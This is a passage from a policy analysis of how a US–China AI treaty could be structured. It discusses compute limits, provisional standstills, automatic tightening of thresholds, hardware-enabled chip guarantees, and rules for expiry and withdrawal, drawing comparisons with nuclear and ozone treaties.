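Threatening throttling is another way to discourage delay, and the United States could do it without China's consent. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also lead China to invest more in making its own chips. If China expected to need the United States less in two years, it would have a good reason to let the deadline pass.

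Governments could also tie their obligations to events instead of dates. Under Wagman's approach, certain warning signs would trigger restrictions. This suits a technology whose pace nobody can predict, and governments may find it easier to accept a restriction that might never apply. But they would have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and AI companies would hold most of the evidence. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has started to work with could help, if Chinese companies accepted them too.

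### Limits before the treaty takes effect

The MIRI drafts let people keep using most models trained before the start date and restrict only large amounts of further training. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to train their largest models in the months between adoption and entry into force.

Companies could do a great deal of computing in this gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A company with 100,000 such chips could therefore perform more than 60 times the banned 10^24 operations in the last week before the treaty took effect.

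A standstill from the first day of the talks would reduce this risk. The 1986 convention let governments apply it provisionally as soon as they signed, and an AI treaty could do the same. Negotiators could also choose a cut-off date in the past, so that a model trained after the talks began would not escape the limits. The 1987 ozone treaty based its limits on what countries consumed in 1986, so countries could not raise their limits by consuming more before the treaty took effect.

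Standstills can also go wrong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, without inspections or a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests, including the largest explosion in history. It must have been preparing these tests for some time. During an AI standstill, companies could collect data, build data centres and design the next model. This risk is a good reason to keep the standstill short and to start some form of checking at once, but not a good reason to forgo the standstill.

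### Keeping the limits up to date

Any fixed limit on computation gets looser with time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a 10^24 limit would allow abilities that would initially have required nine times as much computation. Their treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which should slow the decline, but a single breakthrough can equal years of ordinary progress.

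A veto over changes to the limit can therefore weaken the treaty. Scher and colleagues present their consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty, but it would also let either government block a tightening while the limit became weaker by itself. Both MIRI drafts let the director of the technical body tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the old limit would return after thirty days unless the council approved the change.

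The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically, for instance by two-thirds every year, unless both key states agreed to stop. Neither could then weaken the treaty by doing nothing. But the limit could become much too strict. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, to 10^22, the level below which the MIRI drafts now require no permission. A government that wanted strict limits could refuse to change the schedule, even if the estimate behind it was wrong.

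Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold. Experts could revise it more often than ministers could, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. But Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what would happen if the American and Chinese experts disagreed. In 2025 China had no official institute, although five organisations did similar work.

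*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closest to combining a hard deadline with a supermajority, though for updating rules rather than adopting a treaty. It proposes putting a tamper-resistant processor on every AI chip to enforce the agreed rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would then lock until its owner installed the next set.

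New rules would need signatures from every member of a small group of major governments or blocs. With five signatories, any one could block a change, but any three could extend the old rules and keep the chips running. Without the majority extension, any one government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A government that had secretly found a way around the locks could use this to shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

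Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority approve new rules. They expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, because the others could otherwise write rules that slowed down its chips. That seems right for the United States and China, but less convincing for middle-sized countries, which might prefer a supermajority because it would stop either power from vetoing everything. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one of the signatories.

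Their extension rule also means the deadline puts little pressure on a government that likes the old rules, since it needs only two of the other four to keep extending them. The deadline would be hard only if the signatories could not extend, and then a failed negotiation might shut down hospitals' AI systems along with the dangerous ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that locked chips could still allow a basic set of uses, but they think this would be very difficult to build into early versions.

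### Expiry, renewal and exit

Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties still could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

A fixed term makes it easier for a government to join when it is unsure how dangerous AI is, and there can be no dispute about when a five-year term ends. But as Finke acknowledges, companies that expected the treaty to end could spend its last year preparing for a burst of development. The end date would also be an obvious time for them to lobby. And if renewal requires everyone's agreement, the party that most wants to resume the race can demand concessions for staying.

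MIRI's drafts have no end date because MIRI thinks it could take decades to make superintelligence safe. A treaty without an end date can still collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of its members could decide how long to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995. An AI treaty could have a five-year term and then continue unless its members, including both key states, voted to end it. A single government could still leave, but it could not end the treaty for everyone by refusing to renew.

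The right notice period for leaving the treaty depends on how quickly a country could become dangerous. Finke proposes four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about that long. If a non-member started building one, a member could leave in time to respond. But four months would also give the remaining members very little time if the departing country were the dangerous one.

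The MIRI drafts require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips under supervision. This would protect the other countries if the departing one obeyed, but a government leaving to build powerful AI would probably keep its chips. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, though this would be much harder to agree on than a notice period.

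### Signs that the treaty is failing

A vague central obligation would be the easiest problem to spot. For example, the Shenzhen agreement on military AI does not explain what human involvement requires. If a draft treaty promised to limit "dangerous training" but left the numerical limit to a later meeting, each government could sign with a different limit in mind.

Negotiators might also adopt a precise limit and postpone the question of how to check it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had violated it. A narrower treaty that inspectors could check would be safer than a broad one they could not, even if the narrower treaty left out something important, as the 1963 treaty did.

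A treaty could have many signatories and still lack the countries that matter. It would be more useful to know what share of the world's AI chips the members hold, and whether new chips are going to countries outside the treaty, than to know how many countries have signed.

The most urgent sign would be a rush to build before the limits began. If companies started their largest training runs early or timed new data centres to open just before the start date, the treaty would be speeding up the development it was supposed to slow. The negotiators would then need to start the standstill sooner, even if parts of the text were unfinished.
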